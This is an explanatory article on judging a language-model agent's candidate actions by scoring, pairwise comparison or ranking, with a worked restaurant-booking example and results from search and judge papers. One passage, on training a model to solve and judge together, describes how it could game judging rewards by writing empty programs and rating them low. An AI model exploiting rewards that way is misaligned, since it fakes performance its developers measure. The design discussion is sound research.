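# Ranking versus scoring a language model's candidate actions

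## Asking a model to value its own next actions

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model. At each step, the model reads the task and the current situation and proposes an action, such as clicking a button or running a command. Because language models generate text by sampling, the same situation can yield several candidate actions, and the program needs a way to choose among them. One common way is to have a language model, often the same one, judge how good they are. The judge's evaluations can guide a search through possible courses of action or serve as labels for training a better agent. The three main methods are to have the judge score each action alone, compare two at a time, or rank the whole set.

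Two groups that added search to web-browsing agents in 2024 chose different formats. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) prompted a model to score the web pages that the agent reached. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) had a model rank the possible next actions, and interpreted the ranking as "driven by an implicit value function", meaning an estimate of how well each action would turn out that the model was never trained to output. The paper contrasted its ranking with Koh's scoring but did not test one against the other. It is still unclear which format works better. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring each candidate independently against scoring it with the alternatives in view on five sets of agent decisions, and neither method did better on all five.

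### Four clicks on a booking page

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a table for four at 7:00 pm on Friday. The agent has opened the restaurant's page. The date is right, but the form still shows two people and 6:30 pm. The model proposes four clicks:

| Click | True chance of a correct booking |
|---|---|
| A: open the party-size menu | 0.70 |
| B: open the time menu | 0.62 |
| C: press "Find a table" at once | 0.35 |
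| D: follow the link to private dining | 0.10 |

Each figure is the chance that the agent ends up with the right booking if it clicks there and then continues as usual. A scores slightly higher than B because this site resets the time whenever the party size changes, and an agent that sets the time first sometimes fails to correct it.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. On a booking site, that includes which tables are free, which the agent cannot see until it searches. Agent Q worked on live restaurant bookings, and Putta and colleagues used the record of past actions plus the current page in place of the full state. An action is one step the agent can take, here a click. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. For a language model, it amounts to the probability that the model samples each action. Suppose that on this page the model proposes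 A 30 percent of the time, B 45 percent, C 20 percent and D 5 percent.

The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected final outcome if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. If a correct booking counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the expected outcome is simply the chance of success, so Q(s, A) = 0.70. The state value, V(s), is the expected final outcome from the state before the agent has picked an action. It is the average of the action values, with the policy's probabilities as weights:

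V(s) = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.564

An agent's chance of success rises from 0.564 to 0.70 if a perfect judge picks the click and the agent then behaves as usual.

Both quantities depend on the policy the agent follows afterward. C is worth only 0.35 because, after searching for a table for two, this agent goes back and corrects the form about a third of the time. A more careful agent would recover more often. None of the four clicks does lasting damage, so all four would have nearly the same value for an agent that made no further mistakes. A judge that estimates Q therefore has to predict what the agent will do later as well as how the website will respond.

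State values and action values are closely related. When the only reward comes at the end, the value of a click equals the value of the page it leads to, or the average over the possible pages if chance plays a part. An agent can therefore evaluate a click by making it and scoring the resulting page, provided it can go back. A judge that has to decide before the click must also guess what the next page will be. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) gives short prompts for judging both states and actions. In a puzzle where the player must combine numbers to reach 24, the prompt lists the remaining numbers, and the model judges that state as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". In a block-stacking task, the prompt describes the blocks and a proposed move, and the model judges the move as "bad".

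### The three formats and what they cost

For the booking page, each prompt would start with the user's request, the agent's past actions and the current page, and only the question at the end would differ.

| Format | Question | Answer | Calls for N candidates | Calls for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | "Proposed click: open the party-size menu. How likely is it to lead to the requested booking, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely)?" | "4" | N | 4 |
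| Pairwise | "Click A: open the party-size menu. Click B: open the time menu. Which is more likely to lead to the requested booking?" | "A" | N(N − 1)/2 for all pairs | 6 |
| Listwise | "Rank clicks A, B, C and D from most to least likely to lead to the requested booking." | "A, B, C, D" | 1 | 1 |

The names describe how many candidates the judge receives at once. The form of its output is a separate choice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, define the input formats separately from the outputs, which may be scores, a ranking or a selection. A judge that receives all four clicks could score each of them or name only the best. The simplest way to turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking is to count wins. If every verdict is correct, A wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none. In *Mid-Harness*, a study of agents that type commands into a terminal, Kang, Hachiuma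 and colleagues (2026) also asked the pairwise judge for comparative scores, so that a clear win could count for more than a narrow one.

The number of calls grows quickly when a program compares every pair. Eight candidates take one listwise call, eight pointwise calls or 28 pairwise calls. With N candidates, a program that needs only the winner could run a knockout with N − 1 comparisons, and one that needs the full order could use a sorting procedure that takes roughly N log N. Both shortcuts assume that the verdicts are consistent, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites the failure of this assumption in putting pairwise sorting on the order of N² comparisons instead.

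The computation a judge uses depends on how much it writes as well as on the number of calls, because it may write out its reasoning each time. With eight candidates per step, the judge in the experiments of Kang and colleagues produced about 600 tokens (word fragments) per run in the listwise format, 7,000 in the pointwise and 125,700 in the pairwise. The pairwise judge made three and a half times as many calls as the pointwise one and wrote about 18 times as much. Ranking a list can also take more than one call. Agent Q built its ranking by repeatedly asking for the best action and removing it from the list, which takes three calls for four clicks.

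Pointwise scores on a coarse scale can hide the difference that matters. Suppose a judge scores the four clicks from their exact true chances, giving 1 for anything below 0.20, 2 from 0.20 up to 0.40, and so on in equal bands. The clicks then score 4, 4, 2 and 1. The two best clicks tie, and a program that breaks the tie at random gets an average chance of 0.66 instead of 0.70. A cut-off at 0.65 would separate A from B, but whoever sets the scale does not know in advance where the close calls will fall, and five grades must produce a tie among six or more candidates. A finer scale helps only if the judge can use it. Another remedy is to average repeated answers. Koh and colleagues allowed their judge just three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, but averaged 20 answers for each page, which yields scores in steps of 0.025. At that rate four candidates need 80 answers, so the pointwise format loses much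 of its efficiency advantage.

### From preferences to hidden values

A pairwise verdict is a letter, not a number, but many verdicts together can reveal numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. It gives each item a hidden value h and makes the chance of preferring A to B the logistic function of the difference:

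P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(A) − h(B))))

Equal values give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. To apply the formula to the booking page, take the log-odds of success as the hidden values. The log-odds of a chance p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which comes to 0.847 for A and 0.490 for B. The difference is 0.358, and the formula gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.358)) ≈ 0.59

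A judge that followed this model would pick A over B 59 times in 100, and A over D about 95 times in 100. If the agent tried A and B independently and exactly one of them led to a correct booking, the chance that it was A would also be 0.59.

The model does not require log-odds. In the theoretical argument behind Agent Q, Putta and colleagues put the action values themselves into the logistic function. The difference between A and B is then 0.08, which gives a preference probability of only 0.52. Even a click certain to succeed would be preferred to one certain to fail just 73 percent of the time. The values inferred from the same verdicts therefore depend on how values are assumed to produce verdicts. A judge that answers "A" on every call fits neither version well, since no finite difference in hidden values makes a preference certain.

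Preferences also don't determine the overall level of the success probabilities. Subtracting 2 from every log-odds figure lowers the chances for A and B to 0.24 and 0.18, but the probability of preferring A stays at 0.59. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* about models trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, which constrains only differences between scores. Someone who knew that A succeeds 70 percent of the time could work out B's chance from the preference. Without a known success rate for one of the actions, nobody could tell a promising page from a poor one by the preference alone.

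### What an estimate can be faithful to

A model has an implicit value function if its judgments behave as if they came from action values, though no one trained it to output them. The claim does not require finding those numbers inside the network. A single ranking cannot test it, because some set of four numbers fits any ordering of four clicks, but several judgments together can contradict it. For example, no numbers fit a model that ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. Fixed action values also cannot explain a model that reverses A and B when a fifth click is added to the list, since Q(s, a) does not depend on which other actions are available.

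A judge could pass all these tests and still put D first every time, making its verdicts consistent but its values wrong. Whether the values are right depends on whether they should match the real chance of success, the model's own choices, or human judgment. These three differ on the booking page.

The model proposes B most often, 45 percent of the time, although A is more likely to succeed. Sampling can measure this preference with little compute. Koh and colleagues drew 20 outputs at each step, counted how often each action appeared and kept the most frequent ones as branches for the search. Li describes evaluators that rely entirely on such counts, assuming that more frequent actions are better. A judge that ranked B first would match the policy's preference but be wrong about which action is more likely to succeed. The risk of this error is greatest when one model both proposes and judges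 actions, because its ranking may reflect the same biases that produced the proposals.

Human judgment can differ from both. A reviewer who marks each click as correct or incorrect would probably accept A and B and reject C and D, which erases the difference between a chance of 0.35 and one of 0.10. Liu and colleagues distinguish step labels that estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer from labels that record whether the step itself is correct, and they note that a logically correct step need not have the higher chance. Human preference is another target, and the usual one in research on judges of written answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that researchers often measure pairwise judges by their correlation with it. People's approval may be close to the goal for an essay or a chat reply, but for a booking it is evidence only to the extent that people can foresee what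 the website and the agent will do.

A stronger model's judgments can stand in for any of these targets. Kang and colleagues trained a small judge on comparisons made by a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the share of situations where the two agreed on the best command from 38.5 to 57.8 percent. They note that this measures agreement with the stronger model, not whether the action was correct or the task succeeded. The small judge may also have learned the stronger model's mistakes.

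Q means the real chance of success, which is the hardest to check because someone has to find out where the rejected actions would have led. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) reports a test of this kind, though its candidates were whole agent set-ups for answering a question rather than single clicks. The experimenters ran all four or five candidates twice for each of 600 questions, and fixed the value estimates before looking at any outcomes. Over hundreds of questions, two runs per candidate are enough to show that choosing by estimated value beats choosing at random, but they are far too few to rank two close candidates in one state. On the booking page, A and B would each need about 280 runs before the gap of 0.08 reached twice its standard error, and each run would have to start from the same page with the same tables free.

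Most experiments with agents therefore test the judge indirectly, by letting it choose at every step and counting how many tasks the agent completes. This reflects real success, but it tests only the judge's top choice. A judge that swapped the values of C and D, or rated all four clicks 0.2 too high, would still choose the same click and get the same result.

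## The case for comparing actions in pairs

An agent choosing among four clicks on the booking page needs to know only that A is the best, not that it succeeds 70 percent of the time. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for pairs on this difference. It cites the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone solving a particular problem should not first solve a more general and more difficult one. Scoring is the more general problem here, because exact scores would determine every comparison but could remain unknown even if every comparison were correct. Comparing therefore cannot be harder than scoring. The principle does not establish that comparing is easier for language models, since a model that compared two clicks by silently scoring each one would make the same mistakes in both formats.

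Supporters also argue that a second candidate gives the judge something to measure the first against. A judge that sees only click B has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) compare pairwise judging to an eye test, where the patient cannot name the right prescription but can say which of two lenses is better.

A second candidate can also expose a mistake in the first. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B rate its own answers to a contest problem about the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. One wrong answer, 576, came from assuming that all three numbers exceed 1. When the model rated this answer alone, its average score over 20 ratings was 9.95 out of 10. When it rated the answer in random groups of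 four, the average fell to 2.60. One of those groups included the correct answer, 1/576, and the disagreement led the model to notice the faulty assumption. The effect depends on which answers appear together. Since 45 of the 128 answers in the pool were correct, a single random partner would have been correct about 35 percent of the time, and at least one of three partners about 73 percent of the time.

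On the booking page, seeing B next to C could remind the judge that the time is still wrong. But the judge would not learn from any of the four clicks that the site resets the time when the party size changes.

### Comparison-based tree of thoughts

Zhang and colleagues started from tree of thoughts, a search method. At each stage of a problem, the model proposes several next steps, called thoughts, scores each one and continues from the best. In Game of 24, the puzzle of combining numbers to reach 24, a thought is one calculation with two of the remaining numbers.

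In the comparison-based version, the program pairs the thoughts at random instead of scoring them, asks the model which thought in each pair is more promising, and discards the other. It repeats this with the remaining thoughts until K are left. The model then proposes new thoughts from each of the K, and the next round begins. On arithmetic questions, the program kept three thoughts per round and generated twelve from each.

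Random pairing can discard a good action when K is more than one. Suppose the program keeps two of the four clicks after one round. There is a one-in-three chance that A meets B, and then even a perfect judge discards B, the second-best click, and keeps C. The method reduces this loss by re-entering discarded thoughts in later rounds. Ordinary tree of thoughts returns to an earlier thought only when the current ones score below a threshold, which someone has to choose in advance. Re-entry needs no threshold, but it requires the judge to compare thoughts that start from different situations.

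Another variant allows for noise in the model's verdicts. It repeats each comparison until one thought's share of the wins is clearly above half or the program reaches a limit. The idea comes from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option from unreliable comparisons. Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, proved that a knockout of this kind needs a number of comparisons on the order of

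(γ²N / ε²) × log(1/δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the tournament finds a candidate that the best one would beat at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of the time. The best candidate's edge over a close rival may be at most γ times its edge over a weaker one, which limits how irregular the preferences can be. Each match needs more comparisons in later rounds, but the number of matches halves every round, so the total number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, N.

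The experiments fell far short of the conditions this proof requires. Telling a 60–40 preference from an even one with 90 percent confidence can take about 150 comparisons of a single pair, and Zhang and colleagues allowed three. They also set γ to 0.1, which is too small for the proof's assumptions to hold. In practice, the variant worked much like a majority vote over three comparisons.

The proof also assumes that repeated verdicts are independent and that the better candidate wins more than half of them. If the model usually prefers the worse candidate, repeating the comparison makes the wrong result more likely. Buvanesh and colleagues scored candidates repeatedly and attributed 66 to 87 percent of the ranking error left after 20 rounds to systematic mistakes of this sort.

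Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those in use today. AQuA is a set of 254 multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | AQuA | Game of 24 | Sudoku 3×3 | Sudoku 4×4 | Sudoku 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each thought | 57.1 | 34.3 | 86.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Score each thought several times | 57.6 | 40.0 | 96.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
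| Score, and keep old thoughts | 58.0 | 39.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Compare in pairs | 59.0 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Compare, and keep old thoughts | 61.4 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| The same, with up to three comparisons per pair | 63.0 | 41.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Only the difference between the rows "Score each thought" and "Compare in pairs" isolates the effect of the format. Comparing in pairs gained about five questions on AQuA and two puzzles on Game of 24. Both gains are smaller than the scoring method's standard deviation across runs, which was 2.1 points on AQuA and 3.9 on Game of 24. The Sudoku set had ten puzzles of each size, and the experimenters ran each three times, so comparing in pairs gained one success in 30 attempts on the largest puzzles and four in 30 on the smallest.

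On Game of 24, scoring repeatedly or keeping old thoughts helped more than switching to pairwise comparison did. But repeated scoring tripled the cost per puzzle, while comparison cost the same as scoring once. On Sudoku, comparison cost about half as much. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that comparing pairs is economical than that it is more accurate.

### V1 and "calibration collapse"

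*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a stronger claim for pairs, using newer models. The models wrote complete solutions to programming and mathematics problems and then judged them. The paper argues that a judge scoring one solution at a time has nothing to compare it with, and that its scores suffer "calibration collapse", meaning that they vary from call to call and plausible wrong solutions get high marks. On one programming problem, the model scored 12 of its 16 solutions at 10 out of 10, including nine of the 12 wrong ones. The program broke the tie by taking the first solution on the list, which was too slow to pass.

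In V1 the judge sees two solutions and rates both from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and the gap between the ratings r(i) and r(j) sets the weight of the result:

w(i, j) = max(|r(i) − r(j)| / 9, 0.1)

A candidate's overall score is its weighted win rate,

μ(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(i, j) / Σ w(i, j)

where v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the sums run over all of i's comparisons. The program chooses the pairs in two phases. During coverage, it makes sure that every candidate meets at least two opponents. It then spends the remaining calls on Swiss rounds, named after a system for chess tournaments, which match candidates with similar scores.

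Suppose the program applies this to the four clicks. In the first coverage round, the judge rates A 9 and D 2, then B 8 and C 4. The second round pairs the two winners and the two losers. The judge wrongly rates B 8 and A 7, and it rates C 5 and D 2. A now has a win weighted 7/9 and a loss weighted 1/9, for a score of 0.875. B has won twice and leads with a score of 1. Their scores are the closest, so the Swiss phase pairs them again. If the judge now rates A 8 and B 6, A rises to 0.90 and B falls to 0.71. The earlier mistake lowers A's score only slightly because the margin was narrow. But the formula ignores the strength of the opponents. Most of A's winning weight comes from beating D, which B would also have done easily.

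With 16 solutions per problem, V1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on the CodeContests programming test from 66.1 percent with pointwise scoring to 73.3 percent, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's from 39.4 to 46.1 percent. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight fixes for each of 300 real software bugs. The chosen fix worked in 33.3 percent of cases when the model compared fixes in pairs and 28.3 percent when it scored them individually.

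Some of this gain could come from extra computation, since V1 made up to 48 comparisons while the pointwise judge made 16 evaluations. Singh and colleagues therefore also gave both programs the same total of 64 calls for generating and judging solutions. The pairwise program generated 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons, while the pointwise program generated 32 solutions and scored each once. Qwen3-4B then averaged 45 percent on the programming tests with pairs and about 33 percent with single scores. However, the pointwise program did not average repeated scores, the obvious remedy for ties. It used its extra calls to generate more solutions, including more wrong ones that could tie at 10.

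Buvanesh and colleagues made the missing comparison, matching the methods by dollar cost, averaging repeated pointwise scores and using pools of 128 solutions. Even in this stricter test, judging candidates together produced fewer systematic errors than judging them alone, but it did not always lead to a better final choice. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark where Singh and colleagues had found pairwise comparison more accurate, all the methods reached similar peak accuracy.

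The two groups also disagree about which pairs to compare. In experiments on LiveCodeBench v6, V1 solved 76.3 percent of problems when it matched similar candidates and 72.5 percent when it matched them at random. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave stable rankings with less computation, although V1 made fewer systematic errors on the programming problems. Random pairs may have worked for them because they averaged the ratings. V1 averages wins, so a candidate that happens to meet weak opponents can score too high.

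Singh and colleagues report cases where pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring. For one fault in the Django web framework, the pairwise judge chose a longer fix that changed two files and introduced new errors over a short, correct one. On a programming problem with one correct solution among 16, the comparisons ranked that solution last. The pointwise program chose it only because all 16 had scored 10 and it was first on the list.

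### A test on single moves

Most of this evidence concerns finished answers. Guan and Du also tested the choice of a single action, White's 14th move in 300 positions from grandmaster games. A model proposed eight moves for each position, and a smaller model judged them. The chess engine Stockfish then evaluated the position after the chosen move, measured in pawns.

The judge used five prompts, each about one aspect of a move, such as its logical soundness. In the pointwise version, the judge answered yes or no to each prompt for one move at a time, and the move with the most approvals won. In the pairwise version, the judge used each prompt to decide which of two moves was better, and a knockout tournament determined the final choice. Guan and Du also ran the tournament with a general question about which solution was better.

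| Method | Moves from GPT-5.2 | Moves from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled move, no judge | 1.378 | 0.018 |
| Five aspects, approve or reject each move | 1.856 | 0.056 |
| Five aspects, compare moves in pairs | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| General question in pairs, asked once | 1.314 | 0.051 |
| General question in pairs, asked five times | 1.519 | 0.093 |

When both methods used the same five aspects, comparing actions in pairs beat yes-or-no approvals by 0.13 and 0.11 pawns. However, approvals are a coarse form of scoring, since five of them yield only six possible totals. The pairwise judge also made more calls, 70 per position against 40, because it compared every pair in both orders.

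The wording of the question affected GPT-5.2's moves more than the format did. Asking about the five aspects instead of asking the general question five times improved the moves by 0.46 pawns. Asking the general question only once led to worse moves than using no judge. The same pattern appeared on the AIME mathematics contest, where comparing answers with the general question five times reached 69 percent, while approving single answers by aspect reached 78 percent. Guan and Du did not try the general question on one candidate at a time, so their results cannot show whether it works better for comparing pairs than for scoring single candidates.

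### What choices reveal about values

Singh and colleagues also give a statistical reason for calibration collapse. They argue that in choice models such as Bradley-Terry, choices determine only the order of the hidden values. Absolute scores would therefore have no common scale.

If a judge always picks the click with the higher value, its verdicts reveal only the order of the values. Chances of 0.70, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.10 produce the same verdicts as chances of 0.99, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the judge is inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula describes, how often it prefers A to B also gives the difference between their hidden values. Enough repeated verdicts then determine all the values up to a constant added to every one. A lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs less random, would make the same gaps look larger.

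In both cases the argument concerns what an observer can infer from choices, so the limit applies to pairwise verdicts. A pointwise judge reports a number directly, and nothing in the statistics prevents it from using a consistent scale. Whether models are poor at scoring solutions in isolation is an empirical question, and the many scores of 10 in the V1 experiments are better evidence for this than the theorem. V1's judge also rates each solution in a pair as well as comparing them. The weighted win rate treats ratings of 9 and 8 the same as ratings of 3 and 2, even though the first pair of solutions is good and the second is bad.

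### Training one model to solve and judge

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to write programs and judge pairs of them at the same time. For each problem, the model wrote four solutions and made four judgments. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test. To reward a judgment, the training program rescaled both ratings to a 0-to-1 scale and compared each with the correct value, which was 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. A rating within 0.2 of the correct value earned more the closer it was, and any other rating earned nothing.

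Two details of this scheme prevent shortcuts. Without the cutoff at 0.2, the judge learned to rate everything near the middle, which is never badly wrong. Training also used only pairs with at least one correct solution, because otherwise the model could earn judging rewards by writing empty programs and rating them low.

The experimenters trained a second model in the same way, except that it judged one solution at a time. With 16 solutions to choose from, the pair-trained model solved 53.9 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench v5 and the other model solved 47.4 percent. Part of this difference came from the test, because the pair-trained model made 32 comparisons and the other made only 16 evaluations. In single attempts on CodeContests, a cleaner comparison because no judge chooses among solutions, the pair-trained model was about six points ahead. Both models learned to match an absolute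 standard, correct or incorrect, so the benefit came from seeing a second solution rather than from giving up scores.

### From pairs to a ranking

A program still has to turn the verdicts into a choice or a ranking. The main methods differ in how many comparisons they need and what they lose.

| Method | Comparisons for N candidates | For four | For eight | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin, counting wins | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | Counts narrow and easy wins alike |
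| Elo ratings | All pairs or a sample | Up to 6 for all pairs | Up to 28 for all pairs | The overall level of the values |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 3 | 7 | The order of the losers |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 6 or 7 | 14 or 15 | The saving over a round robin when N is small |
| Swiss, with log₂ N rounds | (N/2) × log₂ N | 4 | 12 | The order of candidates with equal records |

Elo ratings, which chess players use, put the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The Bradley-Terry judge of the booking page prefers A to B 59 percent of the time. On the Elo scale, it would put A 62 points above B and 529 above D. Unlike a count of wins, a candidate's rating depends on which other candidates it beat.

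With the same judge and a random draw, A wins a knockout 53 percent of the time and B wins 36 percent. The average chance of a correct booking is 0.63, compared with 0.56 if the agent clicks without a judge. A wins 61 percent of the time if it meets D first, but only about half the time if it first meets B or C. Averaged over random draws, though, the knockout picks each click with the same probability as a round robin that breaks ties at random. With four candidates and this kind of judge, the round robin's three extra comparisons help to rank the losers but do not improve the choice of winner.

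A round robin gives more protection against errors that form a chain. Suppose a judge is wrong whenever two clicks differ by less than 0.30 and right otherwise. A program that compares A with B, then the winner with C, then that winner with D, gets a close comparison every time and ends with D, the worst click. In a round robin, A and B share first place with two wins each. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) analyzes this trade-off between the number of comparisons and the guarantee. The winner of a round robin is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the margin within which the judge is unreliable, however the judge decides the close comparisons.

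In practice the differences have been small. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, trained two judges to reason about a pair of responses before choosing one, with a reward of +1 for picking the correct response and −1 otherwise. They used the judges to choose among eight answers to each mathematics problem. With the larger judge, Elo ratings selected a correct answer 90.3 percent of the time and a knockout tournament 90.0 percent. Judging each pair eight times and taking the majority raised these figures to 90.5 and 90.4 percent.

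Guan and Du found similarly small gaps on a task where the model had to complete a legal chess move. With GPT-5.2's proposals, a knockout reached 70.0 percent, a Swiss tournament 70.3 and double elimination 72.3. Randomly redrawing the knockout bracket gave results from 68.7 to 71.3 percent. The gap between Swiss and knockout must be chance, because with eight candidates and three rounds of pairing by record, the one unbeaten candidate has won exactly the matches that a knockout champion would have won. V1's Swiss phase can do more because it keeps comparing close rivals until the budget runs out.

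An agent that needs only the best click can use a knockout tournament, but training often requires a value for every candidate. Guo and colleagues used Elo ratings as rewards when training another model. They matched each of eight responses against four random opponents. That makes 32 matches, four more than comparing every pair once, so sampling opponents didn't reduce the number of comparisons at this size.

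Waiting time can matter as much as the number of calls. A round robin can run all its comparisons at once, while a knockout has to finish each round before starting the next, because the winners form the next pairs. For eight candidate clicks, the knockout makes a quarter as many calls but takes about three times as long.

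## The case for scoring each action alone

A program that scores candidates one at a time doesn't need a tournament. Scoring eight possible clicks takes eight model calls, which can all run at once, and sorting the scores gives a full ranking. The ranking may contain ties but never a cycle, because numbers can always be put in order. Scoring the candidates again may produce different numbers and therefore a different ranking, and a ranking without cycles can still be wrong.

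Each score is also independent of the other candidates. The judge scores click A from the request, the page and the click itself, so adding or removing D cannot change the result. Action values don't depend on the other candidates either, so separate scores are a natural way to represent them. If the model later proposes a fifth click, scoring it takes one more call, while comparing it with each of the existing clicks takes four. Supporters also expect surface features such as a confident tone to have less influence on a judge that sees only one candidate.

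A score belongs to a single candidate, so a program can store it and use it later. Suppose the agent clicks A and reaches a page that looks hopeless. It can go back and try B, whose score it already has. A ranking of the four clicks would also put B next, but the program could not use that ranking to judge whether B is more promising than a link the agent passed over three pages earlier.

Scores can also show that every option is bad. Suppose the restaurant takes online bookings only for parties of two. All four clicks would then fail, but a comparison would still produce a winner. If a judge gave every click 1 out of 5, the program could stop and advise the user to phone. The program would need a threshold below which it rejects an action, and that threshold is useful only if a low score means the same thing on every page.

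### How searches use scores

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced the search method that Zhang and colleagues later adapted to pairs. They prompted GPT-4 to judge a position in Game of 24 by trying a few calculations with the remaining numbers and ending with a label, which the program converted into a number. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) gives a version of this prompt with three worked examples. For 4, 4 and 10, the label is "confident" because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. For 11 and 12, the label is "impossible" because no operation works. For 5, 7 and 8, two attempts give 20 and 21, and the label is "likely" because the numbers are "within a reasonable range".

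In fact, no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24. The label is a rough guess, and Yao and colleagues argued that it only has to be good enough to guide the search. Their program collected three evaluations of each partial solution and kept the best five partial solutions at each step. It solved 74 percent of 100 hard puzzles, and 45 percent when it kept only one at each step. GPT-4 solved 4 percent when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass.

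These results show that searching helps, but not that scoring works better than comparing. In a creative writing task, where success is harder to score directly, Yao and colleagues instead had the model compare several plans and vote for the best.

The judge that Koh and colleagues used on web pages in 2024 received the task, screenshots of the pages so far, the past actions and the current web address. It could answer that the agent had succeeded (worth 1), had not yet succeeded but was on the right track (0.5), or had failed (0).

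The program kept unexplored pages in a queue ordered by score. It repeatedly took the top page, scored it, tried up to five actions from there and added the resulting pages to the queue. Each new page temporarily took the score of the page before it, because scoring it immediately would have meant more backtracking, which was slow because the program had to reset the website and repeat the earlier actions. After 20 pages, or once a page's score reached a threshold, the program returned to the best page it had found. On the booking page, all four clicks would start with equal priority, and the program would have to try them to find out which was best.

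Search raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from 18.9 to 26.4 percent on 910 web tasks. On a subset of 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues also varied the number of answers averaged for each page, which was normally 20:

| Source of the scores | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5 |
| One answer per page | 28.5 |
| Average of 5 answers | 32.5 |
| Average of 20 answers | 37.0 |
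| The true outcome | 43.5 |

Averaging accounted for 8.5 of the 12.5 points that search added. The last row shows that better scores could have added at least another 6.5 points. Both systems used models far weaker than today's, but later searches kept the same basic parts.

Koh's program always continued from the page with the highest priority. In *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025), the model instead chooses at each step whether to continue from the current position. If it continues, it gives every available action a value between 0 and 1, and the program takes the action with the highest value and stores the others in a queue. Otherwise, the program resumes from the stored action with the highest value.

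Herr and colleagues compared this method with a best-first search like Koh's and with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a fixed formula to balance promising branches against little-explored ones. Countdown is a version of Game of 24 with other targets, played here with seven numbers. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Method | Countdown, GPT-4o | Countdown, o3-mini | Sudoku 6×6, GPT-4o | Sudoku 6×6, o3-mini |
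|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 11.1 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 32.6 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| LLM-First Search | 47.4 | 79.0 | 2.2 | 25.3 |

LLM-First Search uses scores but is not strictly pointwise, because one prompt lists all the available actions and asks for a value for each, so a value can depend on the alternatives. The best-first search scored each resulting position separately and did much worse, but it also didn't let the model decide when to switch branches. Herr and colleagues also left out the averaging of repeated answers, which had produced most of Koh's gain. The table therefore cannot show which way of scoring is better.

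### Learning values by looking one step ahead

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, trained a judge to give better scores without telling it which tasks had succeeded. Their method, self-taught lookahead, tries several actions from a page and has the current judge score each page that follows. The highest of these scores becomes the training target for the original page:

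y(s) = γ × max over a of V(s′)

Here s′ is the page that action a leads to, and γ is a discount factor, which can make later success count for less. If γ is 1 and the judge scores the pages that the four booking clicks lead to at 0.65, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the target for the booking page is 0.65. The judge learns to write out the best action, the page it leads to and the reason for that page's score, and then the target. When it later scores an unfamiliar page, it predicts this next step without taking it.

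The method needs numerical scores, since a ranking of the four clicks would not provide a target for the page before them. The target also assumes that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action. With exact values, the booking page would get 0.70, the value of click A, instead of the 0.564 the agent achieves with its usual mixture of clicks. When the scores are noisy, taking the highest tends to overstate the value further.

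Mendes and Ritter trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They had it choose among actions proposed by GPT-3.5 on 500 new tasks, with three attempts at each. The share of tasks solved rose from 26.4 to 36.6 percent. With GPT-4o making the choices instead, the share was 40.6 percent, but at about ten times the cost.

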